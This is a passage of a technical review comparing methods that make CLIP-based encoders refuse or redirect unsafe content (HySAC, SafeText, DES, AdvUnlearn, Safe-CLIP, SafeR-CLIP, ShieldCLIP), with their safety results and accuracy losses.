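*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (Poppi, Kasarla et al., 2025) argues that an encoder should recognise unsafe content instead of forgetting it. Like Safe-CLIP, its model, HySAC (Hyperbolic Safety-Aware CLIP), starts from CLIP and the ViSU data, but it turns each image or text into a point in hyperbolic space, where the distance from the centre indicates whether the content is safe.

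HySAC arranges captions and images in hyperbolic space, where a circle's circumference grows exponentially with its radius, rather than in proportion to it as on a flat sheet. This leaves far more room near the edge than near the centre, which suits a hierarchy with a few general concepts in the middle and many specific cases further out. HySAC treats a caption as more general than an image, because many images fit the same caption, and an unsafe scene as a special case of a safe one. The intended order from the centre outwards is safe captions, safe images, unsafe captions and unsafe images.

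HySAC gives each point $p$ an ordinary vector $\tilde p$ and one extra coordinate, $p_0=\sqrt{1/\kappa+\lVert\tilde p\rVert^2}$, where $-\kappa$ is the curvature of the space. The distance between two points is

$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}\,\cosh^{-1}\!\Big(\kappa\,\big(p_0q_0-\tilde p\cdot\tilde q\big)\Big)$$

Training uses contrastive losses like CLIP's, but with this distance in place of cosine similarity. The losses match safe captions with safe images, unsafe captions with unsafe images, and each safe caption or image with its unsafe counterpart in the other medium.

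A second group of losses creates the order. Each point $q$ has a cone that opens away from the centre, with a half-angle of

$$\omega(q)=\sin^{-1}\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert\tilde q\rVert}\right)$$

The cone narrows as $q$ moves outwards, since a specific concept covers fewer cases than a general one. Training penalises a safe image that lies outside its caption's cone, an unsafe caption outside the safe image's cone, and an unsafe image outside the unsafe caption's cone. In the gun and cake example, the gun caption should end up inside the cake photograph's cone, and the gun picture inside the gun caption's cone.

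At search time, the operator can move a query straight towards the centre until it is as far from the centre as safe content typically is, then retrieve its nearest neighbours. On the ViSU test, this ranked the right safe image first for 30.5% of unsafe captions, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP. Without the training loss that places unsafe captions inside the cones of safe images, the figure was 1.4%.

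The operator can also move the query outwards. HySAC then ranked the matching unsafe image first for 81.1% of unsafe captions, compared with 68.4% for the original CLIP and 47.7% for Safe-CLIP. One model could therefore serve both a general search engine and a moderator looking for violent pictures. To limit misuse, Poppi and colleagues planned to release only the inward movement.

The distance from the centre also works as a classifier, but small changes in the threshold have large effects. At a threshold of 0.52, HySAC caught 99.5% of a sample of nude images but wrongly flagged 43.7% of the harmless images in a second, mixed set. At 0.53, these false alarms fell to 16.5%, but the share of nude images it missed rose from 0.5% to 10.8%. The main results in the HySAC paper use the lower threshold for the nude images and the higher one for the mixed set, so no single threshold produces both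 results.

Yousaf and colleagues object that hyperbolic methods are "currently incompatible with downstream applications". They are right about image generators. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that Stable Diffusion's U-Net, the network that draws the image, would need adapting to hyperbolic embeddings. A chatbot's projector would probably not fit either, because HySAC has no preservation loss that ties its vectors to the original encoder's. The objection is weaker for image search, because a search engine that only compares embeddings has no other trained part to replace. Its operator would still have to recompute the index and change the distance formula.

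### Changing only the text encoder of an image generator

Stable Diffusion v1.4 does not use CLIP's image encoder, so SafeText, DES and AdvUnlearn change only the text encoder, and their training data contain no unsafe pictures. All three were tested mainly on nudity.

The three methods give an unsafe prompt different embeddings. For the invented prompt "a nude man on a beach", ideal redirection would produce the embedding of "a man on a beach".

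Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, set no target. They only push the prompt away from its old position. With $s$ for safe prompts, $u$ for unsafe ones, and $\mathcal{T}_0$ and $\mathcal{T}$ for the original and new text encoders, SafeText minimises

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{s}\,\lVert\mathcal{T}(s)-\mathcal{T}_0(s)\rVert\;+\;\lambda\,\operatorname*{mean}_{u}\,\big|\cos\big(\mathcal{T}(u),\mathcal{T}_0(u)\big)\big|$$

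with $\lambda=0.2$. The first term is a preservation loss. The second reaches its minimum when an unsafe prompt's new vector is at right angles to its old one. Many directions satisfy this condition, and nothing in the loss favours one that keeps the man or the beach. In return, the method needs no matched pairs, just 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from a website where users share them.

Hu and colleagues changed the vector's direction because direction matters more than length. When they altered the embeddings of unsafe prompts by a fixed amount, rotating them removed 99.3% of the nude body parts that a detector found in the images, while lengthening them removed 35.7%. The finished SafeText encoder removed 98.7% to 99.4% on four collections of unsafe prompts. The researchers did not measure whether the new images still matched the harmless parts of those prompts.

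*Distorting Embedding Space for Safety* (DES; Ahn and Jung, 2025) moves the embedding of each unsafe prompt toward that of the least similar prompt in a set of safe ones, whereas SafeR-CLIP picks the most similar. With DES, the beach prompt might end up near a prompt about office furniture. Ahn and Jung assume that a larger move makes it harder for an attacker to find a wording that brings the unsafe image back.

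Even these distant safe prompts turned out to have some similarity to the word "nudity". DES therefore subtracts that direction from the target:

$$t_i=s_i^{*}-\alpha\frac{n}{\lVert n\rVert}$$

Here $s_i^{*}$ is the embedding of the least similar safe prompt, $n$ is the embedding of "nudity", and $\alpha$ is 200 (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in UWM). Training raises the cosine similarity between the unsafe prompt's embedding and $t_i$. A preservation loss keeps the embeddings of safe prompts in place, and constrains prompts unrelated to nudity more strongly than those close to it. A third loss gives the word "nudity" the embedding of an empty prompt, so that an attacker who extracts its vector gains nothing useful.

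DES trains in 90 seconds on 6,911 pairs of prompts. It also works on text encoders that have no matching image encoder. Ahn and Jung trained each of FLUX.1's text encoders, including T5-XXL, separately with the same settings as for Stable Diffusion v1.5. The attack success rate, the share of unsafe or adversarial prompts that still produce a forbidden image, was 9.47% on FLUX.1 and 0.52% on Stable Diffusion v1.5. But moving prompts so far may have side effects. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the embeddings bunch together sharply early in DES training and only partly spread out again.

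AdvUnlearn defines its target by what the generator does with the embedding. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, make use of the way Stable Diffusion draws. It starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, using a prediction $\epsilon$ of the noise that depends on the prompt. For an unsafe concept $c$ and a partly finished image $x_t$, AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder so that the prediction becomes

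$$\epsilon(x_t\mid c)\;\approx\;\epsilon_0(x_t\mid\varnothing)-\eta\big(\epsilon_0(x_t\mid c)-\epsilon_0(x_t\mid\varnothing)\big)$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's prediction, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $\eta$ is 1. The bracket is the change that the concept normally makes to the prediction. With the new encoder, the concept has to make an equal change in the opposite direction, so the generator steers away from nudity.

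Training also includes simulated attacks. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program takes 30 steps to find a prefix that makes the generator draw nudity again, then updates the encoder to resist that prefix. To protect ordinary images, each round also compares the old and new predictions for five harmless prompts from a list of 243, which includes prompts such as "a photo of" followed by an object. Each round takes about 79 seconds, so the full training takes about 22 hours on one graphics card.

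This protection was essential. When Zhang and colleagues trained the text encoder with only the erasing loss, without the attacker or the harmless prompts, 3.5% of attacks succeeded, but the FID of ordinary images worsened from 16.7 to 59.1. With the full method, 21.1% of attacks succeeded and the FID was 19.3. Applying the full method to the U-Net instead gave a similar FID of 19.9, but 64.8% of attacks succeeded, which suggests that the text encoder is the better place for this kind of change.

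Because AdvUnlearn trains against one generator, its encoder may work less well in others. The researchers moved the encoder trained with Stable Diffusion v1.4 into three related generators without further training. Attack success fell from 95.7% to 16.2% in Stable Diffusion v1.5, which is very similar to v1.4. In two less similar generators, it fell from 83.1% to 43.0% (Protogen) and from 90.1% to 61.3% (DreamShaper).

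Results from different papers are hard to compare because the attacks differ in strength. Ahn and Jung report that DES cut attack success on Stable Diffusion v1.5 by 63.9% relative to AdvUnlearn, which implies that about 1.4% of attacks on AdvUnlearn succeeded. Zhang and colleagues, who developed AdvUnlearn, measured 21.1% on v1.4, using an attack that adapts its prompts to the model under test. In a direct comparison by Hu and colleagues, SafeText did better than AdvUnlearn on all seven sets of unsafe and adversarial prompts, though by less than one percentage point on two of them. SafeText also changed the images for harmless prompts much less. It scored about 0.21 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference from the original model's images, while AdvUnlearn scored between 0.51 and 0.67. LPIPS favors SafeText, however, because SafeText's preservation loss keeps each safe prompt's embedding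 close to the original.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove unsafe pictures and captions from the data before training a new encoder. Perfect filtering would leave no unsafe associations to correct later. Yousaf and colleagues accept that filtering can be effective but call it computationally infeasible at the scale of LAION-5B, a web collection of more than five billion image-text pairs. Their objection applies mainly to existing encoders, which would have to be fully retrained to benefit from filtering. For a developer who has to train from scratch anyway, the only extra step is running a classifier over the data, as was done for DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion pairs.

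It is less certain how much filtering helps. In their work on Safe-CLIP, Poppi and colleagues also tested the CLIP model trained on DataComp-1B with real unsafe images. They mixed these with 10,000 random images from the web, searched the mixture with unsafe captions on matching themes, and counted how often the top result was unsafe:

| Source of the unsafe images | OpenAI's CLIP | CLIP trained on DataComp-1B | Safe-CLIP |
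|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (nudity) | 57.1% | 55.6% | 8.4% |
| NSFW links from the web (nudity and pornography) | 55.2% | 49.7% | 9.8% |
| SMID (harm, discrimination and other negative themes) | 47.8% | 64.0% | 16.7% |

The model trained on filtered data was slightly safer on nudity and pornography but less safe on the broader themes. When unsafe images were used to search for captions, the results were again close. The DataComp model retrieved unsafe captions 46% to 61% of the time, and OpenAI's did so 41% to 66% of the time.

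This was not a controlled test of filtering, because the two models also learned from different collections of different sizes. The DataComp model is better at matching captions with images in general. On the safe half of the ViSU test, it ranked the right image first for 46.7% of captions, compared with 36.8% for OpenAI's CLIP. A model that is better at matching will also match violent captions to violent pictures more reliably, which could hide a benefit from the filter. A controlled test would train two encoders the same way on equally large samples from one collection, and filter only one of the samples.

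The percentages also depend on the choice of queries. The HySAC paper reports a similar search with 5,000 unsafe captions that were not matched to the theme of the pictures. In that search, OpenAI's CLIP returned an unsafe image for 21.8% of captions on the NudeNet pictures, instead of 57.1%.

Even a perfect filter might not be enough. Hu and colleagues argue that a generator retrained on harmless images can still combine parts of them into a harmful one. Their example of retraining on filtered data, Stable Diffusion 2.1, produced 64% to 78% fewer nude body parts than version 1.4 on their four collections of unsafe prompts. But version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering either.

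## Do systems become safer when the changed encoder is put into them?

Systems become safer in most tests, often by a large margin, but the gain varies widely between uses. The broadest comparison comes from the 2026 work on ShieldCLIP, in which Poppi and colleagues put several changed encoders into the same systems as drop-in replacements. The table shows the percentage of harmful outputs.

| Use | Input | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
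|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image search | unsafe captions from ViSUv2 | 95.2 | 62.9 | 21.0 | 3.5 |
| Caption search | unsafe images from ViSUv2 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 23.1 | 20.8 |
| Image generation (Stable Diffusion v1.4) | I2P prompts | 38.1 | 21.8 | 16.8 | 3.5 |
| Captioning (LLaVA) | real nude images | 58.6 | 14.6 | 17.4 | 12.5 |

The rows use different inputs and definitions of a harmful output, so figures can only be compared within a row. ShieldCLIP did best in all four tests. Its lead over Safe-CLIP was very large in image generation and small in captioning.

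### Search

In the search tests, a result counts as harmful if the top-ranked item is unsafe. Some searches use text to find images, as in an image search engine, and others use an image to find captions, as in a tool that labels uploaded photographs.

The 3.5% rate of unsafe results for text queries depends partly on the training data, because ShieldCLIP was trained on other examples from ViSUv2, the same dataset as the test. Training it on the older ViSU dataset instead raised the rate to 34.5%. On the ViSU test, the version trained on ViSUv2 had a rate of 14.4%, compared with 90.9% for the original CLIP and 51.4% for Safe-CLIP. A random ranking would score about 50% on that test, because half of the candidates are unsafe.

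They also ran searches with real unsafe images from the three sources used in the earlier Safe-CLIP tests. Again, the figures are percentages of harmful top results:

| Query | Source of the unsafe images | Original CLIP | HySAC | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | NudeNet | 57.1 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text | NSFW links | 55.2 | 6.1 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
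| Text | SMID | 47.8 | 19.9 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Image | NudeNet | 65.6 | 15.6 | 28.8 | 70.3 | 0.0 |
| Image | NSFW links | 57.4 | 4.9 | 24.7 | 53.0 | 0.1 |
| Image | SMID | 41.4 | 2.1 | 34.5 | 52.7 | 0.4 |

With 1,000 unsafe images among 10,000 harmless ones, a random ranking would put an unsafe image first for about 9% of text queries. Safe-CLIP's rate on nudity is close to that, while ShieldCLIP's is far below it.

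SafeR-CLIP never returned an unsafe image for a text query, but for image queries it did worse than the original CLIP on two of the three sources. It did much better with synthetic image queries, at 17.7% on ViSU and 23.1% on ViSUv2. A possible explanation is that the encoder learned to redirect images that look generated, because every unsafe image in its training data was synthetic and every safe one was a real photograph. ShieldCLIP's training data include harmless synthetic images, which would make this shortcut less useful.

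However, SafeR-CLIP's own paper reports the opposite pattern. Yousaf and colleagues found harmful results for 3.1% to 18.5% of image queries on the same three sources, and for 16.9% to 37.2% of text queries. The original CLIP also did much worse in their test than in the ShieldCLIP comparison, returning harmful results for more than 91% of queries in both directions. They took their unsafe captions from ViSU, whereas the ShieldCLIP comparison describes captions from ViSUv2, but neither paper explains why the results differ so much. It is therefore unclear whether SafeR-CLIP is weaker on image queries or text queries.

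The ShieldCLIP comparison may also mix two protocols. Its six figures for the original CLIP in the table above are identical to those in Poppi and colleagues' Safe-CLIP paper, where the captions came from ViSU and matched the theme of the images. If the figures were taken from that paper, the original CLIP and ShieldCLIP were tested on different queries. This would not affect the results on the ViSU and ViSUv2 test sets.

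All these tests use unsafe queries, but a search engine can also return an unsafe image for a harmless query. D'Incà and colleagues compared each harmless ViSU caption with its safe image and its unsafe one. The original CLIP rated the safe image as the closer match for 73.1% of captions, and Safe-CLIP for only 50.1%. When harmless images were the queries, CLIP rated the safe caption as the closer match for 87.4% of them, and Safe-CLIP for 81.5%. UWM, which edits weights without training, scored 71.2% with caption queries and 91.4% with image queries.

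D'Incà and colleagues suggest that Safe-CLIP lost useful knowledge during fine-tuning. Redirection itself may also be responsible. Training moves the picture of the gun towards the photograph of the cake, so the cake caption should match both about equally well, and picking between them at random would be right 50% of the time. In a search engine, this could make some unsafe pictures easier to find by accident. The ShieldCLIP comparison does not report how often harmless queries return harmful results, so it can't show whether the newer method avoids the problem.

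### Image generation

For the I2P test, Poppi and colleagues generated five images for each prompt and checked them with NudeNet and Q16. These classifiers flagged roughly 9,000 images made with the original encoder and about 800 made with ShieldCLIP. The rate of flagged images fell in all seven of I2P's categories, for example from 24.1% to 1.8% for sexual content, from 40.5% to 4.5% for hate, and from 50.8% to 4.4% for shocking content.

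DES, which changes only the text encoder, did almost as well as ShieldCLIP, with 3.9%. Someone who only wants a safer image generator may therefore gain little from ShieldCLIP's more elaborate training on both images and text. ShieldCLIP's advantage was larger in Stable Diffusion XL, where it lowered the rate from 33.6% to 4.6%, while Safe-CLIP lowered it to 8.2% and DES to 16.3%. But DES was at a disadvantage there, because the only version available for the larger of that generator's two text encoders targeted only sexual content.

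The researchers also tested ShieldCLIP on prompts designed to get past safety measures. It cut the rate of harmful images from 40.0% to 1.1% on SneakyPrompt, from 41.7% to 1.3% on MMA-Diffusion, and from 62.5% to 0.0% on Ring-A-Bell. The Ring-A-Bell test seems to have used only about 80 images, since every rate reported for it is a multiple of 1.25%, to within rounding. With so few images, a true rate of 3% or 4% could still produce no harmful ones. All of these prompts were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted them to ShieldCLIP would probably succeed more often.

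Some of the remaining failures occur when the harmful element is central to the scene. Others occur when the generator strongly associates a concept with harmful images, an association that a new text encoder may not be able to correct.

The results for Safe-CLIP show how much such rates depend on the test. Three papers measured it with the same generator and prompts:

| Paper | Original encoder | Safe-CLIP | Images per prompt | Classifiers |
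|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe-CLIP* | 35.7% | 22.2% | 5 | NudeNet and Q16 |
| *ShieldCLIP* | 38.1% | 21.8% | 5 | NudeNet and Q16 |
| *SafeR-CLIP* | 37.1% | 16.1% | 3 | NudeNet for sexual content, Q16 for the rest |

Yousaf and colleagues, who reported the lowest rate, retrained Safe-CLIP with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. They also weighted the seven categories equally in their average, but this does not explain the gap, because equal weighting would raise the original paper's figure from 22.2% to 24.0%. The choice of classifier probably explains part of it. For sexual content, Safe-CLIP's rate was 15.9% in the original paper, where either classifier could flag an image, and 1.6% in Yousaf and colleagues' paper, where only NudeNet could. That difference accounts for about a quarter of the gap between the two equally weighted averages. The rest is spread over the other six categories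 and could come from the retraining, the classifiers or both.

These disagreements are large enough to change the ranking of similar methods. Yousaf and colleagues found almost no difference on I2P between SafeR-CLIP (16.0%) and Safe-CLIP (16.1%), but SafeR-CLIP is five percentage points better in the ShieldCLIP comparison. In the same comparison, SafeR-CLIP is slightly worse than Safe-CLIP on prompts from ViSUv2, at 7.5% against 6.1%. The disagreements are much smaller than ShieldCLIP's lead over both methods, but larger than its 0.4-point lead over DES.

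### Captioning

To test captioning, Poppi and colleagues replaced the image encoder in a version of LLaVA and asked it to describe 1,000 real images from each source. They counted a caption as harmful if either of two language models flagged it, and as safe otherwise, even if it misdescribed the picture.

| Source of the images | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
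| NudeNet | 58.6% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 12.5% |
| NSFW links | 32.4% | 7.5% | 10.2% | 6.2% |
| SMID | 8.8% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.5% |

The later methods added little to the reduction that Safe-CLIP had already achieved. In image generation, however, ShieldCLIP cut the I2P rate to about a sixth of Safe-CLIP's. This may be because the training losses act on summary vectors. Stable Diffusion v1.4's input includes the token vector that CLIP uses for its summary, while LLaVA uses the vectors for individual patches.

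Here too, the rates differ between papers. For Safe-CLIP on the NudeNet images, Poppi and colleagues originally reported a fall from 62.6% to 26.7%, while Yousaf and colleagues reported a fall from 75.5% to 31.5%. The two papers used different language models to judge the captions. Both relative reductions are a little under 60%, whereas the ShieldCLIP comparison found a reduction of 75%.

The effect also appears in other chatbots. In LLaVA 1.6, a version of Safe-CLIP trained for higher-resolution images lowered the rate on NudeNet images from 66.4% to 10.0%. LLaVA-OneVision, a 2024 model, uses SigLIP instead of CLIP, and SafeR-CLIP's method lowered its rate from 19.6% to 9.4%.

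Editing weights without training had a smaller effect. D'Incà and colleagues had LLaVA 1.5 describe synthetic unsafe images from ViSU, and 31.7% of its captions were unsafe. UWM, which edits weights in this way, lowered the share to 21.9%, while Safe-CLIP lowered it to 8.0%. Applying UWM to Safe-CLIP lowered it to 3.5%.

### How much comes from fine-tuning alone?

An encoder may become safer simply because developers train it further on harmless data. Yousaf and colleagues tested this with a control: they fine-tuned CLIP on the safe half of ViSU, using only the preservation losses. The control never saw an unsafe caption or image during fine-tuning, but its harmful-output rates still fell:

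| Test | Original CLIP | Safe data only | SafeR-CLIP | Control's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions for NudeNet images | 75.5% | 66.8% | 25.4% | 17% |
| Captions for SMID images | 24.2% | 17.0% | 7.7% | 44% |
| Image generation from I2P prompts | 37.1% | 34.4% | 16.0% | 13% |
| Image search with SMID images | 97.0% | 87.6% | 16.9% | 12% |

Redirection therefore accounts for most of the gain in all four tests, though only a little over half in captions for SMID. Training on ViSU's everyday photographs may also make the encoder less responsive to anything those photographs don't show, harmful or not. The ShieldCLIP comparison has no control for this, so its reductions combine this effect with that of redirection.

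### Can the safety scores be trusted?

The classifiers NudeNet and Q16 labelled ShieldCLIP's training images and also judged the images produced with it. This could make ShieldCLIP look safer than it is. If both classifiers miss a certain kind of harmful image, training treats those images as safe and preserves them, and the test misses them too.

To check for this, Poppi and colleagues judged the images again with LlavaGuard, a moderation model that applies a written safety policy and had no part in labelling the training data. On the I2P images, it gave these rates:

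| Encoder in Stable Diffusion v1.4 | NudeNet and Q16 | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 38.1% | 24.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 21.8% | 11.5% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 16.8% | 8.7% |
| DES | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| ShieldCLIP | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The ranking is the same with LlavaGuard, and ShieldCLIP's reduction is slightly larger (93%) than with the original classifiers (91%). This is good evidence that the reduction isn't specific to the two classifiers that labelled ShieldCLIP's data.

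The absolute rates are less reliable, because they depend on which classifiers are used. With the original encoder, NudeNet and Q16 flagged 40.5% of the images for hate prompts and 24.1% for sexual ones, while LlavaGuard flagged 16.1% and 44.7%. Classifiers can also miss harmful images, even when the rate is low. If a classifier flags 3.5% of images, at most 3.5% of all the images are false alarms, but any number of the unflagged ones could be harmful.

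The captioning test has a similar overlap, because Llama 3.1 8B labelled ShieldCLIP's training captions and was also one of the two models that judged LLaVA's output. The researchers did not repeat the test with an independent judge.

Twenty annotators made 1,200 blind comparisons, each between an image made with ShieldCLIP and one made with a competing method from the same ViSUv2 prompt. They chose which image was safer and which better preserved the prompt's meaning. A tie counted as half a vote for each method. On safety, ShieldCLIP received 88.1% of the votes against Safe-CLIP and 88.6% against SafeR-CLIP. On preserving meaning, it received 76.5% and 73.8%. The third competitor, which changes the generator instead of the encoder, did no better. The study did not include DES, which came closest to ShieldCLIP in the automatic tests.

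The human votes support ShieldCLIP's lead, but they are hard to reconcile with the classifiers' absolute rates. Safe-CLIP's 11.9% share of the safety votes includes half of the ties, so at most 23.8% of the comparisons were ties, and the annotators saw a difference in safety in at least 76% of the pairs. Yet on unsafe ViSUv2 prompts, NudeNet and Q16 flagged only 6.1% of Safe-CLIP's images and 1.0% of ShieldCLIP's, which suggests they would flag an image in at most about 7% of pairs. The annotators may have been comparing mildly unpleasant images that no classifier should flag, or the classifiers may be missing a lot of harmful content.

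## What does the changed encoder lose on harmless inputs?

Safe-CLIP, SafeR-CLIP, ShieldCLIP and UWM all recognise ordinary images less accurately, on average, than the original CLIP. The reported losses range from under 2 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method and the test.

### Zero-shot accuracy

Zero-shot classification is the most common test of this loss, because it covers many subjects and involves no extra training that could make up for the encoder's mistakes. D’Incà and colleagues ran it on 17 datasets, none of them about unsafe content. The original CLIP averaged 72.7%, UWM 61.3% and Safe-CLIP 54.2%. The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these ten datasets show:

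| Dataset | What the encoder has to recognise | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | UWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | objects in photographs that fooled earlier classifiers | 68.6% | 34.4% | 57.2% |
| EuroSAT | land use in satellite images | 60.6% | 27.6% | 45.3% |
| Stanford Cars | car models | 76.6% | 44.6% | 54.4% |
| Oxford Flowers | kinds of flower | 79.3% | 50.7% | 52.3% |
| FGVC-Aircraft | aircraft models | 32.6% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
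| Food-101 | dishes | 93.1% | 78.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 kinds of object and animal, in tiny images | 77.3% | 63.9% | 69.5% |
| SUN397 | places and scenes | 65.2% | 54.5% | 60.5% |
| Caltech101 | common objects | 88.7% | 79.3% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ten kinds of animal and vehicle, in tiny images | 95.2% | 88.8% | 91.1% |

Safe-CLIP lost 33.0 points of accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images but 6.4 on CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes, so the number of choices can't explain the difference. A developer who checked Safe-CLIP only on CIFAR-10 would expect a minor loss, and might then find that it mislabelled almost three quarters of their satellite images. Even on CIFAR-10, the share of mislabelled images more than doubled, from 4.8% to 11.2%. In general, Safe-CLIP lost most on unusual images and on classes that look alike, and least on everyday objects and scenes.

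UWM involves no training, but it still lost 11.4 points on average and 27.0 on flowers. It did better than Safe-CLIP on every dataset except aircraft and textures. D’Incà and colleagues also tried deleting the weights that a gradient calculation linked to unsafe matches. Two versions of this averaged 56.3% and 43.3%, so how much editing reduces performance depends heavily on which weights a method selects and what it does to them.

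### How much of the loss comes from fine-tuning itself?

Any further training can make a model forget things, even if the training data are harmless. The control experiment by Yousaf and colleagues, in which they fine-tuned CLIP on only the safe half of ViSU, helps to separate this effect from that of redirection. They measured zero-shot accuracy on 11 datasets, and also measured how often each encoder ranked the right photograph first for a harmless caption:

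| Encoder | Zero-shot accuracy | Harmless search, ViSU | Harmless search, NSFWCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 36.8% | 69.6% |
| Safe data only | 67.3% | 54.5% | 78.9% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 52.0% | 81.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 49.1% | 76.6% |

Safe-CLIP's loss in zero-shot accuracy splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{74.3-52.2}_{\text{total: }22.1}=\underbrace{(74.3-67.3)}_{\text{fine-tuning: }7.0}+\underbrace{(67.3-52.2)}_{\text{redirection: }15.1}$$

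For SafeR-CLIP, the same calculation gives a loss of 7.0 points from fine-tuning and 7.1 from redirection. SafeR-CLIP's closer targets and other changes therefore removed about half of the loss from redirection, but couldn't reduce the loss from fine-tuning on ViSU. The split is approximate because redirection and preservation compete during training, and their effects may not simply add together.

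On some subjects, fine-tuning itself lowers accuracy more than the safety training does. The original CLIP recognised 77.7% of the flowers in this test, the control 60.5%, SafeR-CLIP 52.3% and Safe-CLIP 43.6%. Training on harmless everyday photographs alone thus lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, about two thirds of SafeR-CLIP's total drop. The preservation losses did not prevent this because they only preserve the encodings of captions and photographs in the training data.

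Yousaf and colleagues report that Safe-CLIP lowers accuracy by 22%, meaning 22 percentage points. The original accuracy was 74.3%, so the relative drop is 30%. The 8.0% that they say SafeR-CLIP recovers is also in percentage points.

All 11 datasets are also among the 17 that D'Incà and colleagues used, so the two papers' results can be compared. On these 11, D'Incà and colleagues' figures average 73.8% for the original CLIP and 53.9% for Safe-CLIP, a loss of about 20 points. This agrees fairly well with the results from Yousaf and colleagues, even though they retrained Safe-CLIP with their own settings. UWM averages 61.7% on the same datasets, a loss of about 12 points, which is similar to SafeR-CLIP's 14. But SafeR-CLIP achieved much more redirection, with 27.9% on unsafe ViSU captions against UWM's 3.5%.

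The losses were smaller in SigLIP. Its average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's method and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's. Yousaf and colleagues did not report a control for SigLIP, so its loss can't be split in the same way.

### Why better search results do not show that knowledge survived

Safe-CLIP scored 49.1% on harmless searches in ViSU, against 36.8% for the original CLIP. However, the harmless half of ViSU comes from COCO in both the training set and the test set, and Safe-CLIP, unlike the original CLIP, was trained on COCO captions and photographs. The higher score therefore does not by itself show that the safety change improved the encoder.

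This test can be misleading. The control had the best search score on ViSU, 54.5%, even though it had lost 7 points of zero-shot accuracy. Safe-CLIP scored 5.4 points lower than the control on harmless search. Redirection therefore made search worse even on COCO, but the practice hid this loss when Safe-CLIP was compared with the original.

The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of two methods. UWM uses ViSU examples only to decide which weights to edit, so it isn't trained to match images with text. Its search score fell to 30.0%, compared with the 45.9% that D'Incà and colleagues measured for Safe-CLIP, but its zero-shot accuracy was 7.1 points higher than Safe-CLIP's. D'Incà and colleagues conclude that harmless search on ViSU can't show how much knowledge Safe-CLIP kept.

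Every fine-tuned encoder also beat the original on NSFWCaps, which contains many objects rarely seen in COCO, so the improvement extends beyond COCO's own photographs. Fine-tuning seems to have made the encoders better at matching everyday photographs with one-sentence descriptions. This helps someone searching their holiday pictures, but it is little evidence of how well the encoders handle car models or satellite images.

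### How the choice of benchmark changes the verdict

In the ShieldCLIP paper, Poppi and colleagues tested zero-shot accuracy on six datasets and found much smaller losses:

| Dataset | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 87.6% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| SUN397 | 63.6% | 54.2% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Food-101 | 88.1% | 74.8% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
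| Caltech101 | 74.8% | 64.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| Imagenette | 99.7% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Average | 80.2% | 73.4% | 77.1% | 78.6% |

In the ShieldCLIP paper's tests, Safe-CLIP lost an average of 6.8 points across six datasets, compared with 18.5 or 22.1 in other tests. Most of the difference comes from the choice of datasets. D'Incà and colleagues also tested five of the six and found an average loss of 11.0 points on those five, while the ShieldCLIP paper found 7.9. The sixth, Imagenette, brings the ShieldCLIP paper's average down to 6.8. It contains only ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, and Safe-CLIP lost 1.2 points on it. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, D'Incà and colleagues found a loss of 17.4 points.

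Nearly all the disagreement about the five shared datasets concerns CIFAR-100. D'Incà and colleagues measured a fall in zero-shot accuracy from 77.3% for the original CLIP to 63.9% for Safe-CLIP, while the ShieldCLIP paper reports a slight rise from 60.7% to 61.1%. The two Safe-CLIP scores are close, but the scores for the original CLIP differ by almost 17 points. Zero-shot accuracy depends on the wording of the labels, so one possible explanation is that the ShieldCLIP comparison used labels that suited the original encoder poorly.

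ShieldCLIP lost 1.7 points on average, the least of the three. It gained 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, and without that dataset its average loss would be 2.7 points. On Food-101 it lost 8.6 points, as the share of dishes it mislabelled rose from 11.9% to 20.5%. A recipe app that used the encoder to recognise meals in photographs would make about 70% more mistakes.

The six datasets don't include cars, flowers, satellite images or ImageNet-A, on which Safe-CLIP lost the most. ShieldCLIP probably loses less than Safe-CLIP on these too, since it did better on all six in its own comparison. But its average loss across the 17 datasets could be well above 2 points.

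### Captions and answers from chatbots

Chatbots seem to lose less than zero-shot classifiers. Yousaf and colleagues put SafeR-CLIP's version of SigLIP into LLaVA-OneVision and ran three standard tests. The score fell from 81.8 to 78.0 on MMBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about images, and from 43.2 to 41.3 on MMMU, which uses college-level questions. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, it fell from 89.1 to 87.7. The average loss is 2.4 points, compared with 7.2 points in the same encoder's zero-shot accuracy. (Yousaf and colleagues give the chatbot's loss as 3.6%, which appears to be a relative figure, unlike their 22%.)

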